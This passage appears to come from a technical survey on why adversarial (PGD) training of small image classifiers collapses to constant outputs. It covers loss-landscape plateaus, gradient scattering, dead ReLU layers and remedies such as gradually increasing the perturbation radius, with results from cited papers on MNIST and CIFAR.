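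Two hidden ReLU units can compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁) from the first coordinate. Their sum is |x₁|, and the network's score is |x₁| − 1.5. Under attack, |x₁| is at least 3 − ε for the positives and at most ε for the negative, so all three points stay correctly classified at every radius ε below 1.5. At ε = 1, multiplying the score by 10 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.007.

Even a single hidden unit does better than the constant output. A large multiple of max(0, x₁ − 1.5) gives the positive example on the right a probability near one and leaves the other two points at a probability of one half. The average loss approaches 0.462 at any radius below 1.5.

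At ε = 1.5, no model can have a lower adversarial loss than the constant output, whatever its capacity. The attacker can move the right-hand positive to (1.5, 0), the left-hand positive to (−1.5, 0) and the negative to either of these points. It moves the negative to the point where the model predicts the higher probability p of being positive. The model then assigns the correct label a probability of at most p for each positive and 1 − p for the negative, so the average loss is at least −(2 ln p + ln(1 − p))/3. This bound is lowest at p = 2/3, where it equals 0.637, the loss of the constant output.

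At a radius of 1, a constant output is optimal for a linear model but far from optimal for a network with two hidden units. At a radius of 1.5, it is optimal for both.

The gap can be even larger for two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances. Because the means coincide, the best linear classifier is constant at every radius, even without an attacker. A classifier that predicts the wider distribution only for points far from the centre beats the constant output at every radius, because the wider distribution has a much heavier tail. If the boundary is far enough out, more of the wider distribution's points stay on the correct side than the attacker can push across from the narrower one.

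### Data on which no classifier can do better

In other cases, extra capacity cannot lower the error rate under attack. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) studied two equally common classes with normal distributions of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ. They calculated the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack and proved that a linear classifier achieves it.

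With independent coordinates of variance 1 and an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can reduce each coordinate of the mean by up to ε. If μ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the lowest possible error rate without an attack is about 29%. An attack with a radius of 0.2 reduces the first coordinate to 0.3 and the other two to zero, which raises the lowest possible error rate to 38%. The means are 2μ apart, so at a radius of 0.5 the attacker can shift both distributions to the same place, and no classifier can do better than chance. This threshold is the same for linear classifiers as for all classifiers.

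Useful features disappear one after another as the radius grows. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* describes the corresponding behaviour during training for a loss that is linear in the score. When ε exceeds a feature's mean, gradient descent pushes that feature's weight toward zero and can make it oscillate there.

Checking whether a constant output is optimal on real data requires knowing the lowest loss that any classifier can achieve under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute it for cross-entropy. Each training example i has a number ψᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that a classifier can guarantee for the true class under attack. If an attack can move examples from different classes to the same point, their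 ψᵢ must sum to at most 1, because the class probabilities at that point sum to 1. The lowest possible loss is the minimum average of −ln ψᵢ under these constraints.

If no permitted regions of different classes overlap, every ψᵢ can be 1 and the minimum is zero. In an experiment with three classes of 20 points each, the minimum rose with the radius until it reached the loss of a uniform guess, which is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for cross-entropy. Another experiment applied the method to 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. With the ℓ∞ norm and cross-entropy loss, the solver did not converge at large radii, so the experiment does not show at what radius the constant output becomes optimal on these images.

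Bhagoji and colleagues compared the lowest possible error rate with the results of PGD training, using images of two classes from each of three datasets (the digits 3 and 7 for MNIST). With the attacker's budget measured in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance), training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet reducing the best possible classifier to chance takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two. Training therefore failed at the smallest budget on the dataset whose classes are furthest apart by this measure, which suggests that unavoidable overlap between the classes had little to do with the failure there. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that too many of the attacked images lay close to the decision boundary. Under an ℓ∞ attack, they found the classes so well separated that the lower bounds on error were uninformative.

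*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites measurements showing that the usual perturbation radii are often much smaller than the distance between classes in real data. If the regions that attacks can reach from different classes do not overlap, some function classifies every training example correctly under every allowed attack. That function does better than a constant output, although a particular small model may not be able to.

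### Convex losses and undecided classifiers

Where the classes overlap under attack, a model can have a low training loss and very poor accuracy. A surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, replaces the error rate during training. It is consistent if the error rate approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate loss does. Many convex losses are consistent in ordinary classification, but *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that under attack, no loss that is convex in the classifier's score is consistent for all data distributions.

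When both classes are equally likely, a model that gives a score of α has an expected loss of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), where φ is the loss as a function of the score multiplied by the label. Because φ is convex, this is never lower than φ(0), so a score of exactly zero, an undecided answer, is optimal. But a classifier whose scores are only close to zero can have positive scores at some points and negative ones at others, and the attacker can exploit the difference.

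*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives an example in which both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attack radius is large enough to move any point in the ball to any other. The constant score 0 minimises the surrogate loss, and its error rate of 50% is the best possible. A classifier that scores 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has a worst-case logistic loss of 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. But its error rate under attack is 100%, because the attacker can move every positive example away from the centre and every negative example onto it.

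Meunier and colleagues also prove that a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification remains consistent under attack if some classifier has a robust error rate of zero, so convex losses do not generally favour a constant output. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss is consistent under attack exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error rate is essentially unique. For two normal distributions on a line with equal variance, it is unique only while ε is less than half the distance between the means. Beyond that radius, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, and the convex loss is no longer a reliable guide to accuracy.

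Other papers study restricted sets of models, using a pointwise version of consistency called calibration. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models in general, and *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) reports a similar result for one-layer networks. Meunier and colleagues object that these papers count a score of zero as an error for both classes. Under that definition, convex losses fail even without an attacker, so the attack does not explain the failure.

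Some non-convex losses avoid the problem. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss is consistent under attack exactly when some score α makes ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) lower than φ(0), so that an undecided score of 0 is never optimal. One such loss is a sigmoid curve shifted to the right, which penalises scores that are only slightly on the correct side. But if the attack removes the information that distinguishes the classes, a confident constant prediction is still as accurate as any other, whatever the loss.

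### Why the linear results do not explain collapse in deep networks

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to deep networks, whose adversarial loss is not convex in the weights. The threshold derived above also depends on convexity. The absence of a downhill direction proves that the constant output is optimal in a linear model, but not in a network with a hidden layer. If all the weights on both sides of the hidden layer are zero, a small change to them alters the output only through products of two small numbers. The slope of the loss is therefore zero in every direction once the output bias is at its best value. This holds at every radius, including zero, where the network could learn without difficulty.

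A constant output can also be optimal for one layer without being optimal for the whole network. In the three-point example, suppose the two hidden units compute max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and training can change only the output layer. When ε ≥ 0.5, the attacker can move all three points to x₂ = 0, where the hidden units give the same values for both classes. The best output layer then gives both units zero weight, which makes the output constant. If training could also make the hidden units depend on x₁ instead of x₂, the network would classify all three points correctly at every ε below 1.5.

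Proving that a narrow network's collapse is optimal requires showing that no setting of its weights has a lower worst-case loss. The results for linear models cover too few functions to prove this. Lower bounds over all classifiers would prove it if they equalled the loss of the best constant output, but the classes are generally too far apart for that at the usual radii. A single better set of weights is enough to disprove optimality, and pruning has produced one for the smallest MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. That network's collapse must therefore result from the course of training, which starts near zero weights, where a large radius makes the gradients small.

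## Why PGD training stalls early, and how a growing radius helps

The smallest MNIST networks collapse at a radius of 0.3 even though robust weights exist for them, so training must be failing to reach those weights. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against PGD on CIFAR-10 at different radii and tracked the gradient norm, the robust error on the training set, and how far the weights were from their starting values.

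### The plateau at the start

Over the first 2,000 updates at a large radius, the network's gradients were small, its weights stayed close to where they started and the error remained high. Larger gradients at a small radius moved the weights away quickly, and the error soon fell. A LeNet on MNIST showed the same pattern over its first 500 updates.

The loss on this plateau is almost exactly that of a constant output. Ten randomly initialized networks had an average loss on MNIST of 2.303 (ln 10) without an attack and 2.343 at a radius of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the average was 2.303 without an attack and 2.307 at 8/255. Under attack, an untrained network does slightly worse than a constant classifier. On MNIST, it can recover the difference of 0.04 just by responding less to its input, but any larger improvement requires features that survive the attack.

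The linear model from the previous section suggests why the gradients are small. At zero weights, the steepest downhill slope of its adversarial loss is q(1 − q)(D − 2ε), where q is the share of positive examples and D is the distance between the class means in the attack's norm. With equally common classes and D = 1, the slope is 0.25 without an attack, 0.05 at a radius of 0.4 and zero at 0.5. A deep network also starts from small weights, where the attack can cancel most of the simple differences between the classes. Because it can represent functions that a linear model cannot, its gradient may vanish at a radius where good solutions still exist.

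The ResNet-18 left the plateau at 8/255, so the large radius only delayed training for a network of that size. In a narrow network, every unit in a layer can die during such a delay, and the weights before that layer then stop changing.

### Gradient scattering

A large radius also makes the gradient less consistent. The training gradient depends on the worst-case input, which depends on the weights. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case input from one side of the permitted region to the other and change the gradient abruptly.

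Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^{θx}), which falls as θ decreases. The attacker changes the input to 1 + ε when θ is positive and to 1 − ε when θ is negative. Very close to θ = 0, the slope of the loss is half the attacked input. Without an attack, it is 0.5 on both sides of zero. At ε = 0.6, it is 0.8 just above zero and 0.2 just below, so the slope becomes much gentler as the optimiser crosses zero. At ε = 1.2, it is 1.1 above zero and −0.1 below. The loss then rises in both directions from θ = 0, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model's output is constant.

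For a general model with a smooth loss, they prove a limit on how much G, the gradient of the adversarial loss, can differ between two settings of the weights:

$$\|G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;M\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon C$$

Here the constant M limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move with the input held fixed, and C limits how fast it changes as the input moves with the weights held fixed. The proof first changes the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ but keeps the worst-case input for θ₁, which changes the gradient by at most M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. It then replaces that input with the worst-case input for θ₂. Both inputs lie within ε of the original input, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the replacement changes the gradient by at most 2εC.

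The first term shrinks to zero as the two settings of the weights approach each other, but the second does not. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. In the one-weight model, C is ½ at θ = 0, so 2εC equals ε, the size of the jump (0.6 or 1.2). The bound for ReLU networks needs additional constants because their gradients jump whenever a unit switches on or off, even without an attack.

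The bound permits such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen in practice. Liu and colleagues tested this by shifting the weights of trained networks by equal amounts in opposite directions and comparing the resulting attacks. The two attacks were very similar when the direction was random, but much less alike along the direction in which the loss curves most, where the robust error also rose sharply.

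Untrained networks appear to be more sensitive. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) moved the starting weights a short way in a random direction. The gradient of the PGD loss changed abruptly, while that of the ordinary loss changed much more smoothly. The gradients for the same data also agreed less in direction from one epoch to the next in PGD training than in ordinary training.

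### Small gradients early, large gradients late

At the end of training, the effect of the radius on the size of the gradient reverses. Over the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training and larger at larger radii. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights were still fluctuating when training stopped. The solutions were also sharper at larger radii, meaning that the loss curved more strongly around them.

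They give a theoretical reason for the late gradients as well. For a long run of stochastic gradient descent with a small constant step size, they bound the share of updates at which the gradient is longer than γεC. They state the bound as 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), but rearranging the last inequality in their proof gives

$$\frac{4}{(\gamma-2)^2}$$

This bound is slightly weaker than the published version and gives no information for γ up to 4. At γ = 12, it allows at most 4% of updates to have such long gradients, compared with 3.2% in the published version. In both versions, most gradients must eventually fall below a level that is proportional to the radius and is zero only in ordinary training. Since this level is an upper limit, the evidence that the gradients stay large comes from the measurements.

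The early and late problems need opposite changes to the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient in each update. A lower rate would help the weights settle at the end but would slow their escape from the plateau. Adam partly compensates for small gradients by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient. This may be why, in the trials of initialisations and optimisers, only combinations that used Adam had any successful runs. But Adam cannot make inconsistent gradients consistent, and most of its runs failed too.

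### Random labels

Dong and colleagues found a case in which PGD training failed to converge even though the network clearly had enough capacity. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet, ten times the usual width, at a radius of 8/255. Random labels leave no pattern to learn, so the network had to memorise every image together with the region around it.

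The same network succeeded when they used TRADES, another form of adversarial training, whose loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities for the unchanged and attacked images, weighted by β = 6. In a run without regularisation, the network predicted the random labels of 99.80% of the unchanged training images and 99.55% of the attacked ones. Its accuracy on unchanged test images was 9.79%, about the same as guessing.

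Weights with a very low adversarial loss therefore existed, but PGD training did not find them. Dong and colleagues then tried two larger networks, weaker attacks, three optimisers and several learning rates, and PGD training failed every time. It converged at a radius of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above. The contrast with TRADES also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with two other architectures, and with an ℓ2 attack.

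The two losses differ most at the start. When a network's output barely depends on the input, the divergence in TRADES is close to zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is small too. The ordinary loss then dominates, and the network first learns the unchanged images. Dong and colleagues observed that accuracy on unchanged images started to rise within the first 25 epochs, while robust accuracy did not. The gradient of the divergence grew later, and the network then learned the attacked images as well. PGD training has no such first phase because it trains only on attacked images.

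To test this explanation, they trained on a mixture of the two losses,

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. Training on random labels then converged, even though the loss at the end was exactly the one on which PGD training had failed from the start.

Training on random labels is an artificial task, and these networks are far larger than the ones that collapse on MNIST. However, PGD training also failed to converge with the true labels at a radius of 64/255, where TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy, and at 8/255 when 80% of the labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, the correctly and incorrectly labelled images had gradients of nearly the same size, so the incorrect ones could easily outweigh the useful ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at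 first, which was enough for the network to start learning.

Too strong a penalty can also produce a nearly constant output. GradAlign, a regulariser for training with one-step attacks, penalises the network when the loss gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. This penalty is close to zero for a network whose logits change very little, and almost linearly. On SVHN, too strong a GradAlign penalty gave near-constant classifiers at radii of 6/255 and above. Because the failure depended on the strength of the penalty, a lack of capacity cannot fully explain it either.

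### Raising the radius gradually

If the large radius causes the plateau, training can begin with a smaller one. Liu and colleagues raise the radius from zero according to one of two schedules, where d is the current epoch and D is the length of the warm-up period:

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\epsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D},\qquad \epsilon_{\cos}(d)=\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

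They cap the result at the target radius. For MNIST, the target was 0.4, with ε_max set to 0.8 for the linear schedule and 0.6 for the cosine schedule. If D covers the whole run of 100 epochs, as their description implies, the radius after 10 epochs is 0.08 on the linear schedule but only about 0.015 on the cosine schedule. The linear schedule reaches 0.4 at epoch 50 and the cosine schedule at about epoch 61, leaving a large part of the run for training at the full radius.

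The benefit was greatest in narrow networks. At a radius of 0.4, LeNets with w = 2 and w = 4 failed to converge when the radius was constant, while both schedules gave competitive results. Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the constant radius, so the comparison, if anything, favoured it. In the pruning experiments, a w = 4 network had trained from scratch at a constant radius of 0.3, so the width needed to avoid collapse seems to increase with the radius. The schedules reduce that width without weakening the final attack.

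The full-size LeNet (w = 16) learned even with a constant radius, but it did better with a schedule. The table gives its test error in percent at a radius of 0.4.

| Radius during training | Unchanged images | PGD, 50 steps | AutoPGD, 100 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.56 | 8.58 | 15.18 | 19.58 |
| Cosine schedule | 1.08 | 6.64 | 14.36 | 16.78 |
| Linear schedule | 1.06 | 6.69 | 13.91 | 17.05 |

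The error under PGD fell from 8.58% to about 6.7%, but PGD misses many weaknesses in these networks. The error was roughly twice as high under AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and higher still under Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients. The improvement is still real, because the error under Square Attack also fell, by 2.5 to 2.8 points, far more than it varied between runs.

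On CIFAR-10, where the networks did not collapse, the schedules mattered less. With a linear schedule, a ResNet-18's error under PGD fell from 55.00% to 53.46%. For a VGG network, an older design without residual connections, the error under PGD barely changed (56.22% to 56.09%), but the error on unmodified images fell from 28.25% to 23.56%.

Liu and colleagues also tried repeating the warm-up, which they call periodic adversarial scheduling. They reset both the learning rate and the radius after epochs 100 and 150, saved the network at the end of each period and combined the predictions of the three saved networks. With a cosine schedule for the radius, the ResNet-18's error under PGD was 48.57%. Resetting only the learning rate and keeping the radius constant already lowered the error to 48.98%, so nearly all of the gain came from resetting the learning rate and combining networks.

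### Warming up the learning rate instead

Many training recipes start with a low learning rate and increase it over the first few epochs, so Liu and colleagues tested this as an alternative to growing the radius. They kept the radius at 0.4 and raised the learning rate linearly from zero over the first 10 epochs, with five runs for each of three final rates. At a final rate of 0.0001, the full-size LeNet did worse than with the best radius schedule. At 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs went well and others failed to converge.

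Lowering the learning rate only shortens the steps, so the plateau in the loss remains, its gradients are still small and inconsistent, and the network moves even more slowly. Gradually raising the radius changes the loss, so the first updates are nearly those of ordinary training, which has much larger gradients. By the time the attack is strong, the weights are far from those that produce a constant output.

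With Adam at a constant learning rate, both radius warm-up schedules also gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. They sped up training when the rate was low and prevented divergence when it was high.

### Starting from weights trained at a smaller radius

Radius warm-up can also be a single jump. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* trains an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3 for 30 epochs, then for 5 more at 0.4, a radius at which training from random weights had failed. The network reached 98% accuracy on unchanged images and 90% under PGD at a radius of 0.4. Raising the radius gradually from 0 to 0.4 gave 98% and 91%. A network trained only at 0.3 had 15% robust accuracy at 0.4.

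The same method worked on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, though less well. Increasing the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 gave 75% accuracy on unchanged images and 32% under attack at 16/255, compared with 87% and 18% for a network trained only at 8/255. Increasing it to 32/255 reduced accuracy on unchanged images to 33%, and accuracy under attack at 32/255 was 16%, only 6 points above a constant prediction.

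Starting from the weights of an ordinarily trained network did not help. This fits the experiments of Kim and Wang, whose small MNIST networks collapsed under PGD training even though they had probably begun as accurate classifiers. An ordinary classifier may rely on features that a large-radius attack can reverse. It then has to unlearn them, and one way to do that is to respond less to the input. A network trained at a moderate radius has already learned features that survive a fairly strong attack. The intermediate radii therefore seem essential to the warm-up, beyond the benefit of starting from an accurate network.

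To see why the starting point matters, the same paper measured the adversarial loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. From random weights, the loss was convex at small radii but not at large ones, so following the gradient might not lead to the good solution. From weights trained at 0.3, the loss was close to convex even at the larger radius. This makes the explanation plausible, but a straight line is only one of many paths, so the result does not rule out a downhill path from random weights.

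The method also appeared to work on MNIST at radii of 0.5 and above, where no network can beat a constant output, so the training attack must have missed the worst perturbations. A falling loss under PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness at very large radii. The evidence is better at 0.4, where the LeNets that Liu and colleagues trained with schedules classified about 83% of the test images correctly under Square Attack.

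### Annealed attacks

Another way to make early training easier is to run a cruder attack at the full radius. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, increase the number of PGD steps from K_min to K_max over T epochs and shorten the steps to match:

$$K_t=K_{\min}+(K_{\max}-K_{\min})\frac{t}{T},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

The total distance τ that the attack can travel stays the same. On CIFAR-10, with τ = 20/255, the attack begins with 2 steps of 10/255 and approaches 10 steps of 2/255. The reasoning is that the loss changes fairly gently with the input early in training, so a few long steps find a strong perturbation. Later the loss becomes steeper, and two steps are no longer enough.

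The main benefit was speed. On CIFAR-10, Amata took 62% as long as training with 10 steps throughout and gave almost the same robust accuracy (47.62% and 47.31%). On MNIST, training with an attack that grew from 5 to 40 steps reached 91.47% robust accuracy in 698 seconds, compared with 90.56% in 1,086 seconds for 40 steps throughout. Training with 10 steps throughout was faster still but reached only 68.07%.

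These results show that training does not need a precise attack at the beginning, but they come from networks that could learn anyway. Annealing the number of steps may not prevent a collapse, because even a two-step attack can move every pixel to the edge of the permitted range, so the perturbations in early training are still full size. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with random labels, PGD training did not converge when they switched to one-step attacks, but it did when they reduced the radius to 1/255.

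### An attack that depends on the network's confidence

The modified attack of Kim and Wang, which prevented nearly every collapse in their small MNIST networks, adjusts its strength separately for each image. They call it the sensible adversary and show that the resulting loss for an image is

$$\max\Big(0,\,-\ln p_y(x)-\ln\tfrac1c\Big)+\min\Big(-\ln p_y(x+\delta),\,\ln\tfrac1c\Big)$$

where p_y is the probability of the true class, c is the threshold at which the attack stops, and δ is the perturbation that an ordinary PGD attack would find. If p_y is below c even without an attack, the image contributes its ordinary loss. If it is above c but the attack could push it below, the image contributes about ln(1/c). Only when p_y would stay above c under the full attack does the image contribute its full adversarial loss.

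Training therefore becomes harder as the network improves. A network with nearly constant output gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.7 it trains almost entirely on unchanged images. As it grows more confident, more images are attacked. No one has to choose a schedule in advance, and if the network drifts back towards a constant output, the attack weakens again.

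Kim and Wang demonstrated the difference on points in a plane. About (1, 7) lie 55% of the positive examples, the rest lie around (1, −7), and the negative examples lie around (−1, 0). The attacker can move each point a straight-line distance of 1.6. They fitted a linear classifier to the unchanged points, then trained it against each attack for 300 steps. The boundary kept switching between two very different positions under the ordinary attack, but stayed close to the best boundary for unchanged points under the sensible adversary with c = 0.9.

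The threshold for linear classifiers from the previous section suggests why. The class means are (1, 0.7) and (−1, 0), so half the distance between them is 1.06. The attack radius is larger than this, so the constant output has the lowest adversarial loss of any linear classifier on this data. Training against the ordinary attack pulls the weights towards zero, where even a small step can turn the boundary around. The sensible adversary limits how much the attack can add to the loss, so a useful boundary can still have a lower loss than the constant output.

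That limit also reduces robustness to some extent. In a large CIFAR-10 network, the sensible adversary with c = 0.5 gave 90.96% accuracy on unchanged images and 49.14% under a 100-step PGD attack, while TRADES gave 84.92% and 55.40%. Training with the sensible adversary may never apply the full attack to images that are difficult for the network, whereas radius warm-up eventually applies it to every image.

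### Ramping up perturbations of the weights

A similar plateau appears when training perturbs a network's weights instead of its inputs. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this for analogue computer chips, which store weights imprecisely. It compared random noise in the weights with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss and computes the training gradient there.

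In a ResNet-18 trained on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100, large perturbations reduced the gradients throughout training, and the gradients were smallest in the early epochs. The effect was much stronger for SAM, which searches for a harmful perturbation as PGD does, than for random noise. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the effect to SAM quickly driving the weights into flat regions of the loss, where training stagnates before it reaches a low loss.

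They therefore increased the perturbation size ρ from zero during training, either linearly or quadratically. At the highest noise level they tested, SAM's accuracy was 53.61% with a constant ρ, 58.37% with a linear ramp and 60.24% with a quadratic one. With random noise in training, the corresponding accuracies were 61.36%, 62.24% and 65.27%. With a ramp, the best final ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

Part of the improvement was in optimisation itself. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy on the training images at the highest level of weight noise was 12.82% after SAM training with a constant perturbation and 51.64% with a quadratic ramp. The constant-perturbation runs varied widely, but the ramp gave higher average training accuracy at all four noise levels. These results show that starting with a small perturbation can also help when the perturbation is applied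 to the weights instead of the input. They do not show that a ramp rescues a network that gives the same output for every input, because the networks in these experiments still learned with a constant perturbation.

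## How units and whole layers die

Gradient descent cannot revive a dead layer, because the weights that would have to change receive no gradient. This distinguishes a dead layer from a plateau, which training can eventually leave.

### How a ReLU unit dies

For a ReLU unit with inputs h, weights w and bias b, let z = w·h + b and let a be the unit's output. For one example, the gradients of the loss L are

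$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,s\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,s$$

where s is the slope of the ReLU, either 1 or 0.

For example, a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and a bias of 0.1 has a z between 0.1 and 0.7, so it is active for every example. If one large update lowers the bias by 0.9, z lies between −0.8 and −0.2. The unit's output and s are then zero for every example, so both gradients vanish however high the loss is. An update that lowered the bias by only 0.4 would have left z positive for some examples, and their gradients could have made the unit active for more examples again.

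*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment that disrupted single units partway through training with a "learning rate attack". Most units became more important to the network afterwards, and in one of them the distribution of values became about twice as wide. In another, the whole distribution shifted below zero and the unit died.

A dead unit can revive if earlier layers keep learning, because its inputs then change and z may become positive again for some examples. This can't happen in the first layer, whose inputs are the images themselves. Momentum keeps the weights moving for a few updates after the gradient vanishes, but usually in the direction that killed the unit. Weight decay does not help if it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, because z then shrinks without changing sign.

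In adversarial training, whether a unit is dead depends on its response to the attacked images. PGD gets no gradient through an inactive unit, so it does not search for perturbations that would switch the unit on. A unit can therefore be dead during training even though some permitted perturbation would activate it.

### How a layer dies

If every unit in the third layer of a five-layer network is dead, the first three layers receive no gradient and stop learning. The fourth layer receives only zeros, so its weights get no gradient either and its outputs are the same for every image, but its biases can still change. The fifth layer's weights and biases can also change, but this changes the logits equally for all images, so training can only move from one constant classifier to another. If the fourth layer's biases are all zero or negative, that layer outputs zeros as well, and only the biases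 of the last layer can still change.

*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) proves that a network with a dead layer ends up outputting the constant with the lowest loss. This constant is the mean of the targets for squared error and the median for absolute error. The same argument for cross-entropy gives the class frequencies.

If a layer is inactive throughout the permitted regions, lowering the radius cannot revive it, because a smaller radius only removes inputs from those regions. A radius warm-up therefore has to begin before the layer dies.

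Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If a ReLU network is constant over a connected set of inputs, and its weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then some hidden layer is almost certainly zero over that whole set. If a unit in the first layer is active for some input, its output changes when the input moves slightly, because its weights are almost certainly not all zero. The second layer then receives varying inputs, and the same argument applies to it and to each later layer. The output can therefore be constant only if some layer has no active units for any input in the set.

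A dead layer is therefore the natural explanation when the logits are exactly constant. The collapsed MNIST networks may or may not have had one, because their accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether their logits were exactly constant.

Lu and colleagues showed how often a dead layer can make ordinary training fail. They trained a ten-layer network with two units per layer to compute |x|, which two ReLU units can represent exactly. In about 90% of runs, the network ended up outputting only the function's mean value, whichever of the three initialisation methods and eight optimisers they used. In a few runs, it fitted part of the curve and was constant on the rest. As with the small MNIST networks, training did not find a good solution that the architecture could represent, although here there was no attacker.

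### What a skip connection changes

With a skip (or residual) connection around a layer that computes F(h), the next layer receives h + F(h). When all the ReLU units inside F are dead, F(h) is a constant, but h still reaches the later layers, and gradients still reach the earlier ones along the same path. The network can therefore learn without the dead layer, and as the earlier layers change h, some of the dead units may become active again.

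*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) relates the chance that an entire network is dead to the shortest path through it. A skip connection prevents one dead layer from making the whole network constant, but individual units can still die. Layers that no skip connection bypasses, such as the first convolution in a ResNet, remain single points of failure.

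### Why an attack may favour dead units

Liu and colleagues expect adversarial training to favour dead units because an attack can raise the loss only through units whose outputs respond to the perturbation.

In the first layer, an ℓ∞ attack can change z by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a filter with 25 weights of average size 0.1, a radius of 0.3 allows a change of up to 0.75. Training can reduce the damage by shrinking the weights, or by making z so negative that the attack cannot raise it above zero. A unit with small weights still receives a gradient, so its weights can grow again, but a unit whose z is negative on every input is dead and cannot recover because it receives no gradient.

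Killing a unit also removes whatever useful information it carried, so the loss falls only if the perturbation passing through the unit raised the loss by more than that information lowered it. This becomes more likely as the perturbation radius grows. A unit can also become insensitive to the attack without dying. If its weights are zero and its bias is positive, its output is constant, but it can still learn if later layers use it.

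Liu and colleagues write that dead layers usually appear when the network is narrow and the radius is large. Width would matter because a layer dies only when all its units die. If each unit died independently with probability one half, a first layer with 2 filters (w = 1) would die in a quarter of runs, while one with 32 filters (w = 16) would die in about one run in four billion. Units in a real layer do not die independently, since they all face the same attack, so the advantage of width is probably smaller.

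The evidence that dead layers cause the collapse is indirect. Liu and colleagues say their experiment with LeNets of different widths shows that small models are more likely to have dead layers, but they measured only test error. The narrow networks could have failed to converge at a constant radius because a layer died or because training got stuck on a plateau.

They also cite Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, as evidence that adversarially trained networks have sparser weights and activations, and therefore more dead units. The published version does show sparser weights, in pictures of MNIST networks' filters where many more weights are near zero after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels are also sparser. But the paper doesn't report the sparsity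 of activations or the number of dead units.

Neither sparse weights nor sparse activations imply a dead unit. A filter with a single large weight can respond to many images, and a unit that is active for only 1% of the training images still learns from those images.

The networks that Croce and colleagues examined had also trained successfully, with a radius of 0.1 and unchanged images making up half of each batch. Attacks fooled the adversarially trained convolutional network on only 3.0% of the MNIST test images, yet the verification methods could not certify any of them. These methods work well only when most units stay on or stay off throughout the permitted region. Adversarial training had therefore probably left the network with many units that the attacker could still switch on or off, rather than mostly dead ones.

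*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) comes closer to counting inactive units. It examined networks from several robust training methods at a radius of 0.1 and proved that a significant fraction of their units could not change state anywhere in the permitted region around an input. Some of these units were always active in that region and others always inactive. The proof covers one input at a time, so an inactive unit is not necessarily dead, since a unit that is inactive around every permitted version of a "3" may be active around a "7".

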